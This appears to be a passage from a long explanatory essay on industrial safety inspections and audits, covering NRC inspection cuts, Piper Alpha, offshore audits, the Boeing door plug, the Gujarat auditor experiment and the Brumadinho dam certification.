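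The number of findings will now be even harder to interpret, because the commissioners also raised the threshold for recording one. An inspector will generally need to show an actual effect, such as equipment that could not have worked. Problems that might make the plant less reliable in future, or that use up some of a safety margin but leave the equipment working, will count as minor. Companies must still fix them, but most will not appear in the public reports. Many latent failures begin as problems of this kind. The change may well make grading more consistent, which inspectors have wanted for years, but a drop in findings after 2026 will not be evidence that plants have improved.

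A better measure would compare the number of problems revealed by equipment failures or disrupted operations with the number that inspectors found first. The NRC already records both. If a procedure yields few findings and equipment in that area rarely fails, there is a fair case for cutting it. The procedure needs to change if equipment keeps failing because of problems that inspectors missed.

The severity of the problems also matters, and an inspection can be worth its cost even if an inspector finds nothing in an entire career. The NRC allotted eight hours to the boric acid procedure. Spending that time every year at each of the 69 pressurised water reactors then running would have cost about $550,000 a year, even at an assumed $1,000 an hour. The shutdown and repairs at Davis-Besse cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, so preventing one such case every thousand years or so would have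 paid for the inspections. The task force thought eight hours was too short, but even inspections three times as long would have been worthwhile if they prevented one such case every 380 years.

The staff also applied the findings test inconsistently. The inspection of how companies handle their own problems produced 972 findings in ten years, more than any other procedure. The staff proposed to drop its team visit because all 12 white findings came from other parts of the procedure, such as the resident inspectors' daily work. Crowell replied that this misunderstood the visit's purpose, which is to check that the company's system catches problems before they grow into white findings. He also thought that inspectors from outside the plant would judge the system more objectively than the resident inspectors. The Davis-Besse case supports him on both points, but it also shows that a team visit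 can fail. The team that visited in February 2001 passed over the acid on the reactor lid and praised the company for encouraging its workers to raise concerns.

Cybersecurity inspections have found hundreds of deficiencies since 2022, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). The NRC is nevertheless moving them from every two years to every three, which reduces the number from 27 a year to 19. So regulators may cut a procedure's hours because it finds little and seems unnecessary, or because it is a burden, even if it finds many deficiencies.

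The commissioners say they can restore inspections if safety declines significantly. They cancelled a review of the existing engineering inspections that was due after the start of 2027, and ordered a review of the new inspections 24 months after those begin. If the NRC spreads the new inspections evenly over three years, a third of the sites will not have had one by the time of that review. A wider assessment is due in December 2028, but a latent failure that begins now may still be undetected then.

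### What random inspections do to injury rates

Nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether inspections prevent them, but ordinary workplaces have enough injuries for a proper comparison. Regulators often visit after an unusually bad year, however, which distorts any before-and-after comparison, as it would in EPA's proposed study of third-party audits. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoids this problem by studying inspections that Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, had assigned at random.

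"Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss" used insurance claims from 1996 to 2006 to compare changes in injuries at 409 randomly inspected workplaces in high-injury industries and 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than they would otherwise have had (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent (8.3 to 51.3 percent). The study found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or the companies' chances of survival.

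This is good evidence, although the study was not a true randomised experiment. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they built a comparison group by matching workplaces on industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen sites they visited. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review that shares the study's title, therefore classed it as non-experimental and rated its causal evidence as moderate. The reviewers were reassured because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

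Johnson, Levine and Toffel later studied which workplaces a regulator should inspect. Their paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), used data from a federal programme that had also assigned some inspections at random. They estimated that an inspection prevented about 9 percent of serious injuries over the next five years, and that the regulator could have prevented about twice as many by choosing sites better. Simply inspecting the sites where the most injuries were likely would have achieved much of this improvement.

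That approach works when a site's past injuries help predict its future ones. Almost no site has had a catastrophe before, so a regulator trying to prevent one has to target sites using something else, such as the quality of their management or the condition of their equipment. The NRC relied on its opinion of FirstEnergy, which was wrong, and inspecting Davis-Besse less made the NRC less likely to discover its mistake. A regulator that targets its inspections should therefore also choose some sites at random, to test whether its opinions are right.

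The effect of inspections on catastrophes could be smaller or larger than the 9 percent fall in injuries found in California. It could be smaller because the causes of a major accident tend to be hidden and to lie in several places at once, whereas an inspector can see a missing guard on a saw and a manager can fit one the same week. It could be larger if a visit makes managers more careful about everything. The cost of injuries fell by more than their number, which hints that inspections may do more to prevent serious ones, but the two intervals overlap too much to be sure.

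A similar study of catastrophes would be impractical because they are so rare. Suppose that uninspected sites have one accident per 10,000 site-years and that inspections halve the rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 50 accidents in the uninspected group, which means roughly 500,000 site-years. The 94 reactors operating in the US would take more than 5,000 years to accumulate that many.

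Precursors are common enough that the NRC could have run a trial, cutting inspections at a random half of its sites and leaving them unchanged at the rest. At the recent average of 7.4 precursors a year across the fleet, it would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the precursor rate within about seven years, and sooner if it also counted smaller faults such as failed equipment tests. But the cuts apply to every plant at once, so there will be no comparison group.

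## Audits of a company's safety management

British government inspectors visited Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, in June 1987 and again in June 1988. On 6 July 1988 the platform exploded and burned, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that the inspectors had missed obvious deficiencies. He also doubted that such visits could ever show how well a company managed safety. The government accepted his proposal that companies and regulators should audit safety management as well as inspect equipment.

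### What went wrong on Piper Alpha

The disaster probably began with a leak of condensate, a flammable liquid that separates out of natural gas. The platform had two condensate pumps, one of which was out of service for maintenance. Under a separate permit, workers had also removed that pump's relief valve and put a metal cover over the opening, but the cover was not leak-tight. At about 9.45 p.m. the other pump stopped, and the night shift tried to restart the first. They seem to have known about the maintenance but not about the missing valve. Condensate escaped around the cover and ignited.

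A permit to work is a form that authorises one job and is supposed to stop others from interfering with it. Macleod and Richardson (2018) explain in *Piper Alpha* that staff on the platform kept suspended permits in the safety office, not the control room, and filed them by trade instead of by location. An operator who went to check on the pump could easily have missed the permit for the valve. The lead operators did not discuss suspended permits at shift handover either.

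A contract rigger had died on the platform in September 1987, in an accident that exposed the same weaknesses in permits and handovers. A court fined Occidental, which ran the platform, but the weaknesses remained. The death gave inspectors an obvious reason to follow a few permits through a change of shift when they inspected the platform in June 1988. According to Vielvoye (1990), Cullen called the two inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety".

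Staffing was part of the problem. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, told Parliament that the government had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations (Hansard, 1990). The energy secretary, John Wakeham, put the number of inspectors at 60, double the number in 1980. Cullen also questioned whether this type of inspection could work at all. Wakeham told MPs that Cullen had not questioned the inspections' effectiveness "in its own terms", which is hard to reconcile with Cullen's use of the word "superficial".

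Occidental's managers had made a similar mistake. They heard of no problems with the permits and concluded that the system worked, although nobody was checking it properly.

### The safety case

Cullen wanted each operator to write a safety case, a documented argument that it has identified the major hazards on its installation and controls them. The operator must show that its safety management system is adequate and that people would have a temporary refuge and a way to escape in an emergency. A new installation can't start work until the regulator accepts its case, and the operator must update the case regularly and after any significant change. The operator also audits its own system. The regulator reviews some of those audits, carries out others itself, and inspects the installation to see whether the system works. Cullen recommended giving the regulator's role to HSE, Britain's workplace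 safety regulator, instead of the energy department.

A safety case gives inspectors specific claims to test. If the operator claims that the fire pumps start automatically, an inspector can check the switch. On Piper Alpha, the crew usually kept the pumps on manual, despite a recommendation to change this, because a pump that started automatically could suck in a diver. On the night of the fire, nobody could reach the pumps, and the platform's own system put no water on the flames.

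The weakness of the approach is that a company can write a good case for a plant in poor condition. Britain applied similar rules to onshore chemical sites in 1999, and Scott (2001), in *Moving Forward from Assessment to Inspection*, gives an HSE inspector's view of how they worked. A team of specialists assessed each company's safety report and drew up a site inspection plan covering up to four years. Scott examined two accidents that happened before the companies submitted their reports, and asked whether the reports would have given any warning.

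In one accident, leaking gas caught fire and burned two welders. The company had a detailed computerised maintenance system, but nobody had maintained the valve that was supposed to shut off the gas. The permit for the job noted that gas was getting through. In the other, two corroded bolts broke, and 20 tonnes of hydrochloric acid escaped from a tank. The company had inspected the tank on schedule, but its procedure left out the joint that failed, and painters had recently painted over the corrosion. Scott thought the safety reports would have looked fine in both cases, but that a thorough site inspection would probably have found the problems.

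Scott accepted that two accidents examined in hindsight can't prove much. But safety reports could also make a site look worse than it was. When one suggested that a site lacked important safeguards, inspectors went to check and found it in much better condition than the report implied. The regulator also sent many reports back, including 13 of the 52 that one group of inspectors received in early 2001. All this work took up specialists who could have been visiting sites. A safety case is useful for deciding what to inspect, but it is weak evidence that a site is safe.

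### How an audit works

A management-system audit begins with its scope, meaning the sites, activities and period it covers. In the three-yearly audits of US offshore operators, the auditor reviews the system at the operator's offices and visits 15 percent of its facilities. The auditor also needs criteria, the standards against which to judge the evidence. In the offshore audits, these come from 17 required elements, such as hazard analysis, training and emergency response, and from the company's own procedures. Cullen's inquiry found that the permit procedure on Piper Alpha was inadequate, that people did not follow it, that they had not had enough training, and that nobody monitored it. An auditor could check the same four points for almost any procedure.

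The auditor then reads documents, mainly to determine what should exist if the system is working. At the invented chemical plant, the drawings of the rebuilt tank would show a relief valve that was not on the maintenance list. The auditor also interviews staff to check whether the documents are true. A manager might say that the company reviews every near miss, while the operator who saved the tank in August might say that nobody had asked about it.

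Next the auditor watches a sample of real work, such as a valve test or a shift handover. People may work differently when fewer managers are around, so the timing matters. Macleod and Richardson suggest that managers ask themselves when they last audited a critical procedure on the night shift.

The auditor writes up findings, each with its evidence. US offshore auditors sort them into good practices, deficiencies and opportunities for improvement. The company must produce a plan to correct every deficiency, so how the auditor classifies a problem can determine whether the company has to plan a correction. BSEE (2024), the US offshore regulator, noticed that some of the "opportunities" read like deficiencies, although the auditors said their teams took care to agree on each one.

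The plan names the person responsible for each correction, and the company sends BSEE an update every 90 days until it has finished. Putting the relief valve back on the maintenance list would correct the immediate fault. To fix the cause, the company would have to check its other rebuilt equipment and make someone responsible for updating the list after every change. The last step is closure, when someone confirms that the correction worked, not just that the company made it. Companies can easily neglect this. The trade magazine HSM's *Why safety audits fail* describes expensively bound audit reports gathering dust, with the columns for responsibilities and deadlines left empty.

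### Audits of US chemical plants and offshore operators

US chemical companies mostly carry out their three-yearly compliance audits themselves. *In Process Safety* (2021), a conference paper, warns that some companies judge these audits by the number of findings, compare sites by that number, or use it to set bonuses. Counting findings ignores how serious they are and gives managers a reason to hope the auditor misses something.

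Offshore operators send their audit reports to the regulator, so there is much more evidence about what their audits find. The government first required these companies to have safety management systems in October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The commission investigating the disaster wanted the United States to adopt the safety case. According to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), the regulator already used something similar when approving plans for deepwater projects, with good results. To extend it to all offshore operations, the regulator would need many more specialists and inspections lasting several days.

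BSEE analysed 50 audits from late 2020 to 2023 and compared them with earlier ones. It looked separately at five elements of the safety management system that accounted for most of the deficiencies: hazard analysis, management of change, operating procedures, safe work practices, and mechanical integrity (keeping critical equipment in good condition).

| Audit cycle | Deficiencies per audit in those five elements | In the other twelve | Total |
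|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–17 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 9.4 |
| 2017–20 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| 2020–23 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 7.8 |

(The figures are rounded, so they do not all add up exactly.)

The total fell by about a sixth, but all of the improvement was in the other twelve elements, which include record-keeping and training. The five elements in the first column are more closely related to injuries and pipe leaks, and BSEE concluded that progress on them had stalled. The industry's injury and pollution rates had also mostly stopped improving.

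The audits also left out much of the riskiest work. Of the 48 drilling rigs and similar vessels operating in early 2023, half had never been audited, and only 13 had been included in the latest cycle. Companies could argue that a newly arrived rig had too little to audit and that a rig about to leave was not worth auditing. This gap is strange because the system's first rules followed an explosion on a drilling rig. Auditors covered production platforms better, especially in deep water, where they had visited most platforms at least once. But if auditors visit 15 percent of facilities every three years, they reach each one about once every 20 years on average. That may be enough to detect a company-wide failing, but it is unlikely to catch one limited to a single platform.

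For each of the five elements, between 17 and 34 percent of corrective actions dealt only with the symptom. For example, when auditors found lifting slings with unreadable labels, the company removed those slings. Only 5 to 10 percent of the actions involved monitoring whether a process was working and improving it. Three audits found that companies had left earlier deficiencies uncorrected, and one of those companies had no systematic way to complete the actions that audits and inspections called for.

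The 2023 National Academies committee found that the rules were partly to blame, because a company's plan to correct a deficiency does not have to address the root cause. The rules also apply directly only to operators, although contractors do at least 80 percent of the work offshore. In the North Sea, regulators can require contractors to have effective safety management systems of their own. The committee still thought the audited systems had helped the US industry improve, but it found the safety data too poor to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

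An earlier committee had criticised the regulator for keeping audits separate from its ordinary inspections. The regulator's inspectors worked through a list of equipment rules while other staff reviewed the audit reports. In Britain and Norway, the National Academies found, inspectors have training in safety management and know each operator's system, so they can treat a broken valve as a clue to how the company runs its maintenance. Following up violations in this way can be worthwhile, because US facilities with a violation in one year were twice as likely as other inspected facilities to have an incident in the next. Some of that difference is probably due to size and complexity, as with repeat accidents at chemical sites.

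### The Boeing door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after the plane took off from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

NTSB investigators found that the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 so that others could repair some rivets. Boeing's procedures required a record whenever workers removed a part, which would have led to a quality inspection after they put it back, but nobody made one. The next day, when none of the door plug specialists were at work, someone closed the plug without the bolts, and no inspection followed. According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate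 ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the plug then moved upwards gradually over many flights until it came off.

The missing bolts were a latent failure that lasted only 15 weeks, so a perfect annual inspection of the aircraft would have had about a 30 percent chance of finding it in time. The weakness in the process had been visible for much longer. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said that problems had appeared in "numerous Boeing internal audits" and in employees' reports and quality alerts, according to California Insider's *Boeing, FAA Share Blame for Door Panel Flying Off*. Boeing's auditors had found the problem, but the company had not corrected it.

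The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing, also had evidence of it. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* lists the FAA's surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause, because they failed to identify the repeated failures in parts removal and make sure that Boeing dealt with them. An inspector who sees one missing record can treat it as one worker's lapse and close the case when Boeing corrects it. Recognising a pattern requires combining findings from different years and parts of the factory. The NTSB recommended that the FAA change its records and audit planning so its staff could do this. It also wanted the FAA to keep audit records for more than five years and to check whether the previous year's corrections had worked before deciding what to audit next.

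Boeing also had a safety management system, which it had adopted voluntarily. The NTSB concluded that in the two years before the accident the system was inadequate and did not identify risks before they caused harm. The FAA had no formal oversight of the system, so no regulator was responsible for checking whether it worked.

After the accident, the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month and put more inspectors in the factories. In 2024 it required aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems, which gives it the formal role it had lacked. It told CBS News that it had "fundamentally changed" its oversight of Boeing, and it raised the production limit to 42 in October 2025. The higher limit shows that the FAA was more satisfied with Boeing, but the agency had misjudged the company before. A few years without accidents would not be conclusive either. Better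 evidence would be how often workers still remove parts without recording it, and whether the FAA notices.

Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems have also been redesigning the plug so that it stays in place even without the bolts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in June that the FAA was unlikely to certify the new design before 2026. The redesign should prevent this particular accident, but Homendy pointed out that the same failings in the factory could just as easily have left another part of an aircraft unsafe.

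### Do audits only check paper?

Critics of safety audits argue that auditors mostly check documents, and that a good result reassures managers without making anyone safer. *Audit masquerade*, a paper by the safety researchers Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae, examined 327 corrective actions that followed audits. Its subtitle describes audits as providing "comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems". Another of Hutchinson's papers used accident investigations to study how audits fail. Hutchinson added on The Safety of Work, a podcast about this research, that audits involve power and conflicting interests. One of the speakers also said that weak signals are hard to notice.

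Accident investigations can show how audits fail but not how often, because they leave out the audits that prevented accidents. The 327 corrective actions are better evidence of how often audits fail, since they did not all come from companies that later had a disaster.

The offshore audits support part of the criticism. BSEE found that the rules emphasised documentation, and that some auditors repeated much the same general praise in many of their reports. As early as 2012, the National Academies' *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems* urged BSEE to judge what workers did and how they thought about safety, instead of checking paperwork. The National Academies also warned that if auditors test only for a defined standard, the standard becomes the minimum in practice. A company that meets it then has little reason to do more.

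But auditors found most of the deficiencies in safe work practices by going offshore and seeing that people were not following the procedures, rather than by only reviewing documents. The company's response was often superficial. Boeing's internal audits are a similar case. Better auditing would not help much if companies keep correcting only the symptoms.

How long a weakness in management lasts depends heavily on whether the company corrects its cause. Suppose that an audit every three years has a 60 percent chance of finding a certain weakness. If the company always corrects the cause, the formula for how long a defect survives gives an average of three and a half years. If the company corrects the cause only one time in five, each audit has a 12 percent chance of ending the problem, and the average rises to about 23 and a half years. Even an auditor who always found the weakness would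 reduce that only to 13 and a half years. These figures are invented, and they assume that the company is equally likely to correct the cause after every audit that finds the weakness, which is optimistic for a company that has already ignored the same finding twice.

Auditors should start with the findings of earlier audits and check whether the same problems have come back. A repeat finding deserves more attention than a new one of the same severity, because it reveals a fault in how the company corrects problems as well as in the equipment or procedure. BSEE proposed asking companies to explain how they would keep a correction working at all their facilities, and warning their senior managers that failure to do so could lead to enforcement. Spotting repeat findings depends on the regulator keeping old reports and having someone read them together.

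Auditors can also trace one job from start to finish. This takes a few hours and tests several parts of the system at once, including the gaps between departments that nobody in particular is responsible for. On Piper Alpha, an auditor could have picked a pump under repair, asked to see every permit for it, and listened to the day shift hand over to the night shift. The auditor would have had to walk between two offices to find the permits, and would have heard nothing about the suspended ones at the handover.

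At Boeing, an auditor who picked removal records from a file and checked that each was complete could never have found a removal that had no record. It would have been more useful to start from a repaired rivet and ask what workers had to open to reach it. If one removal in ten had no record, tracing ten removals this way would give an auditor a 65 percent chance of finding at least one gap, and tracing 30 would raise the chance to 96 percent.

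Finally, auditors can have someone test the safeguards while they watch. Cullen found that even if the pumps had started, scale would have blocked many of the nozzles in Piper Alpha's fire-fighting system. This was a long-standing problem, and Occidental was still replacing the pipes. Running the system for a few minutes would have shown an auditor more about the platform's fire protection than maintenance records could. But such a test covers only the safeguards that someone has thought to include.

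## Auditor independence: who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor who finds a serious problem must also be willing to report it. In most industries the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again, so an auditor can lose a client by writing an unfavorable report. A reputation for leniency may also attract new clients.

This conflict of interest is nearly universal. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) knew of no audit market where the audited company did not hire its auditor directly. They cite evidence of the conflict's effects from credit ratings, where the company selling bonds usually pays the agency that rates them. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The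 ratings differed more where the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Let B be the future profit that an auditor would lose by reporting a problem honestly, q the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L what exposure would cost the auditor. As a rough calculation, an auditor who cares only about money will lie if B is greater than qL, so a reform has to lower B or raise q or L. If honesty would lose a client worth $500,000 in future profit and exposure would cost $5 million, lying pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. The chance may be far lower than that when the problem is a latent failure.

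Few auditors are this cynical, but money can influence honest ones too. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

### Why use private auditors at all?

Private auditors can make up for a regulator's shortage of staff. The pollution control board in the Indian state of Gujarat oversees about 20,000 plants. Private firms can offer expertise that a regulator lacks. An engineering firm that works on dams in many countries may understand them better than an official who sees a few in one region. Private firms can also hire specialists as soon as they have a contract, while a regulator may have to wait for next year's budget.

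These are good reasons for private firms to carry out audits, but not for the audited company to choose the firm or negotiate its fee. A government can require the company to pay without letting it choose the auditor, as the NRC does through its fees.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, because government inspections seemed to be failing. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The court anticipated that auditors hired by the plants would have a conflict of interest, so audit teams had to requalify every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

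By 2009 the regulator assumed that the audit reports were unreliable and barely read them. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The industry went to court to have the scheme abolished because the regulator never followed up.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put half of 633 plants in each region into a treatment group, then removed the plants that turned out not to need an audit. This left 473, of which 233 were in the treatment group. For those plants, they changed four things:

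- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. These back-checks were unannounced and covered the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
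- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors. The table compares the results, and its last row is calculated from the published figures.

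| | Company hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Share of violations that auditors concealed | About two-thirds | About one-seventh |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 percent of readings, and the reforms cut that share by roughly 80 percent. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 73 percent of old-system plants as just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it. Back-checkers found only 19 percent of the plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

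Some of the difference might have an innocent explanation, since plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. But plants in both groups arranged audit dates in advance, so this can't explain why the reformed audits were so much more accurate.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the reformed system, so the reform did not work simply by bringing in better auditors. This is the most useful result for other industries because it suggests that the same people can produce honest or dishonest audits depending on who hires them and whether anyone checks.

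The experiment tested the four changes as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at an old-system plant also became more accurate at other old-system plants, presumably because they realised they could be checked again. Neither comparison was randomised, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the whole package.

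The reforms also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were real. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

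The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's electricity. Below one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10 percent were. The owner of a plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to fear an honest audit. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

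Increasing government inspections seemed to reduce pollution less than improving audits did. In a parallel experiment, Duflo and colleagues raised the number of official inspections from two to four a year at randomly chosen plants. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly, according to preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). The researchers thought that too many steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. The estimates are too imprecise to prove that better audits are more effective than extra inspections, but they are evidence against the idea that a regulator can make up for bad audits just by inspecting more often.

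### Re-measuring safety management

Back-checks work unusually well for pollution because a second engineer can sample the same pipe by the same method and compare the reading with the limit. Safety audits are harder to back-check. An auditor may have to judge whether a company understands its hazards, and two honest auditors could disagree. The company may also have changed something before the second auditor arrives.

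This weakens the deterrent. In the earlier example, lying became unprofitable once the chance of exposure exceeded 10 percent, so back-checking 20 percent of audits would be enough if back-checkers recognised every false report they checked. If they recognised only one in four, the chance of exposure would be 5 percent and lying would be profitable again.

Random back-checks are less likely to catch a dishonest auditor who writes few reports. If the regulator back-checks each report with a probability of 20 percent, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them checked. For an auditor with only two reports, as might be typical in an industry with few companies, the chance is 36 percent. To reach the same chance in such an industry, the regulator would have to back-check a much larger share of reports.

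A safety regulator can still re-check the factual parts of an audit, such as whether the auditor watched a night shift or traced the jobs listed in the report. It can also test auditors on defects it already knows about. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could do this without creating a hazard if its own inspectors noted ten overdue tests or missing records that posed no immediate danger, and didn't tell the auditor about them. If the auditor reported three of the ten, the estimated probability of detection would be 30 percent. With only ten defects, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the regulator would need to combine results from several audits. It also couldn't tell whether the auditor had been dishonest or careless, although either would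 be a reason to hire someone else.

### Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding decades of mine waste collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil. The mine was owned by Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. More than 13 million cubic metres of sludge poured down the valley, killing 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children, as many accounts do. Many of the victims were workers having lunch in the mine's canteen.

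Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had certified that the dam was stable. This declaration mattered a great deal to Vale. Brazilian mine owners must send the mining regulator one from a specialist auditor twice a year, and must stop operating a dam without one, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

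TÜV SÜD's engineers had serious doubts, mainly about liquefaction, in which solid waste suddenly starts to flow like a liquid. The BBC's *Brazil dam* quotes internal emails that investigators seized. On 13 May 2018, one employee wrote that the study of liquefaction was nearly finished, "but everything points that it won't pass". An attempt to reduce the danger failed in June, and later calculations still fell short of the official requirement. Investigators told the BBC that TÜV SÜD then found a way to sign by attaching conditions to the certificate, such as no explosions near the dam, even though mines routinely use explosives.

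The certificate relied on a safety factor of 1.09, according to *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). A safety factor is the strength of a structure divided by the forces pushing it towards failure, and at 1.0 the structure is about to fail. Overestimating the strength of the waste by 9 percent would therefore have left no margin. After the collapse, TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams, because the calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters".

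TÜV SÜD risked losing other work from Vale if it refused to certify the dam. It held contracts worth €4 million with Vale at and around the site, including one to study liquefaction at this dam and propose solutions. Two other firms had refused to certify the dam and lost the job, according to the BBC. Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026) reports that documents in the Munich court case show TÜV SÜD employees warning in May 2018 that the company could lose contracts if it refused. One of its engineers told police that Vale had pressured him to sign. Vale's lawyers replied that his statement incriminated only him, according to *Brazil’s Vale asks court for inspection firm documents on burst dam*.

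TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It maintains that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that qualified engineers in Brazil followed the law and technical standards, and that the German parent company was not involved. It also points out that government inspectors visited in November 2018 and raised no safety concerns. An inspector looking at the surface can easily miss liquefaction, so the visit doesn't prove that the dam was safe, but it shows that a regulator's independence is not enough either.

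The courts have not yet decided who was to blame. In Munich, two towns and 1,456 relatives and survivors are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million. The court scheduled hearings for 2, 3 and 10 December 2026 to question three of the company's engineers, two Brazilian and one German. A ruling is not due before 2027.

Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide in the Brumadinho dam collapse. As of 1 December 2026, they had not decided whether to bring charges, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a human rights group that backs the victims' complaint. The time limit for prosecution expires in January 2029. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)* reports that the prosecutors expected to finish investigating by early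 2027.

In Brazil, a criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began in February 2026. Agência Brasil (2026) counted 15 defendants, four of them from TÜV SÜD. Hearings are due to run until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury. In April a higher court also revived the case against Vale's former chief executive, Agência Brasil reported.

Vale also faced a case in the United States, where it sells securities. The SEC, the US financial markets regulator, accused it of manipulating dam safety audits from 2016 onwards and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates (SEC, 2022). Vale denied the allegations (Insurance Journal, *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety*, 2022). The case ended in March 2023 with a payment of $55.9 million (NYU Law).

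### Assigning auditors and pooling their fees

If a regulator assigns the auditor, the company can't punish an honest report by hiring someone else, so B falls. The company also can't keep trying auditors until one agrees. If each auditor has a 70 percent chance of refusing to certify an unsafe dam, a company that has to accept the first answer gets its certificate 30 percent of the time, while one that can try up to three auditors gets it 66 percent of the time. A cheaper partial remedy would be to require every auditor who refuses to certify a site to tell the regulator, who would then know to look at it.

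The Gujarat experiment provides good evidence for random assignment as part of a package. Assignment could still fail if the auditor had other business with the company. It might still have sent TÜV SÜD, with its €4 million of contracts, to Brumadinho, so the regulator would also have to exclude firms that sell the company other services. That may leave very few candidates in a specialised field. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need a long time to learn how a company works.

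If a company negotiates the auditor's fee, it can push the fee below the cost of doing the job, as plants in Gujarat did, or withhold payment until it likes the report. Pooling companies' fees and paying auditors a fixed amount from the common fund prevents both. But pooling achieves little if the company still picks its auditor. Auditors on a flat fee can also increase their profit by doing less work, so the Gujarat researchers paired the fee with back-checks.

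Some weaker safeguards still let the company pay the auditor, and sometimes choose it. In 2008, credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge companies upfront, so that a company could not make payment depend on the rating, but companies still chose the agency. After water and sediment overflowed at another Vale mine, Viga, in January 2026, Brazilian prosecutors asked a court in September to order an independent safety audit, paid for by Vale but free of conflicts of interest, according to TNOnline's *MPF aciona Vale por extravasamento na Mina de Viga (MG)*. Vale can pay for the audit without compromising it if someone else picks the auditor and sets the fee.

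### Rotation and cooling-off periods

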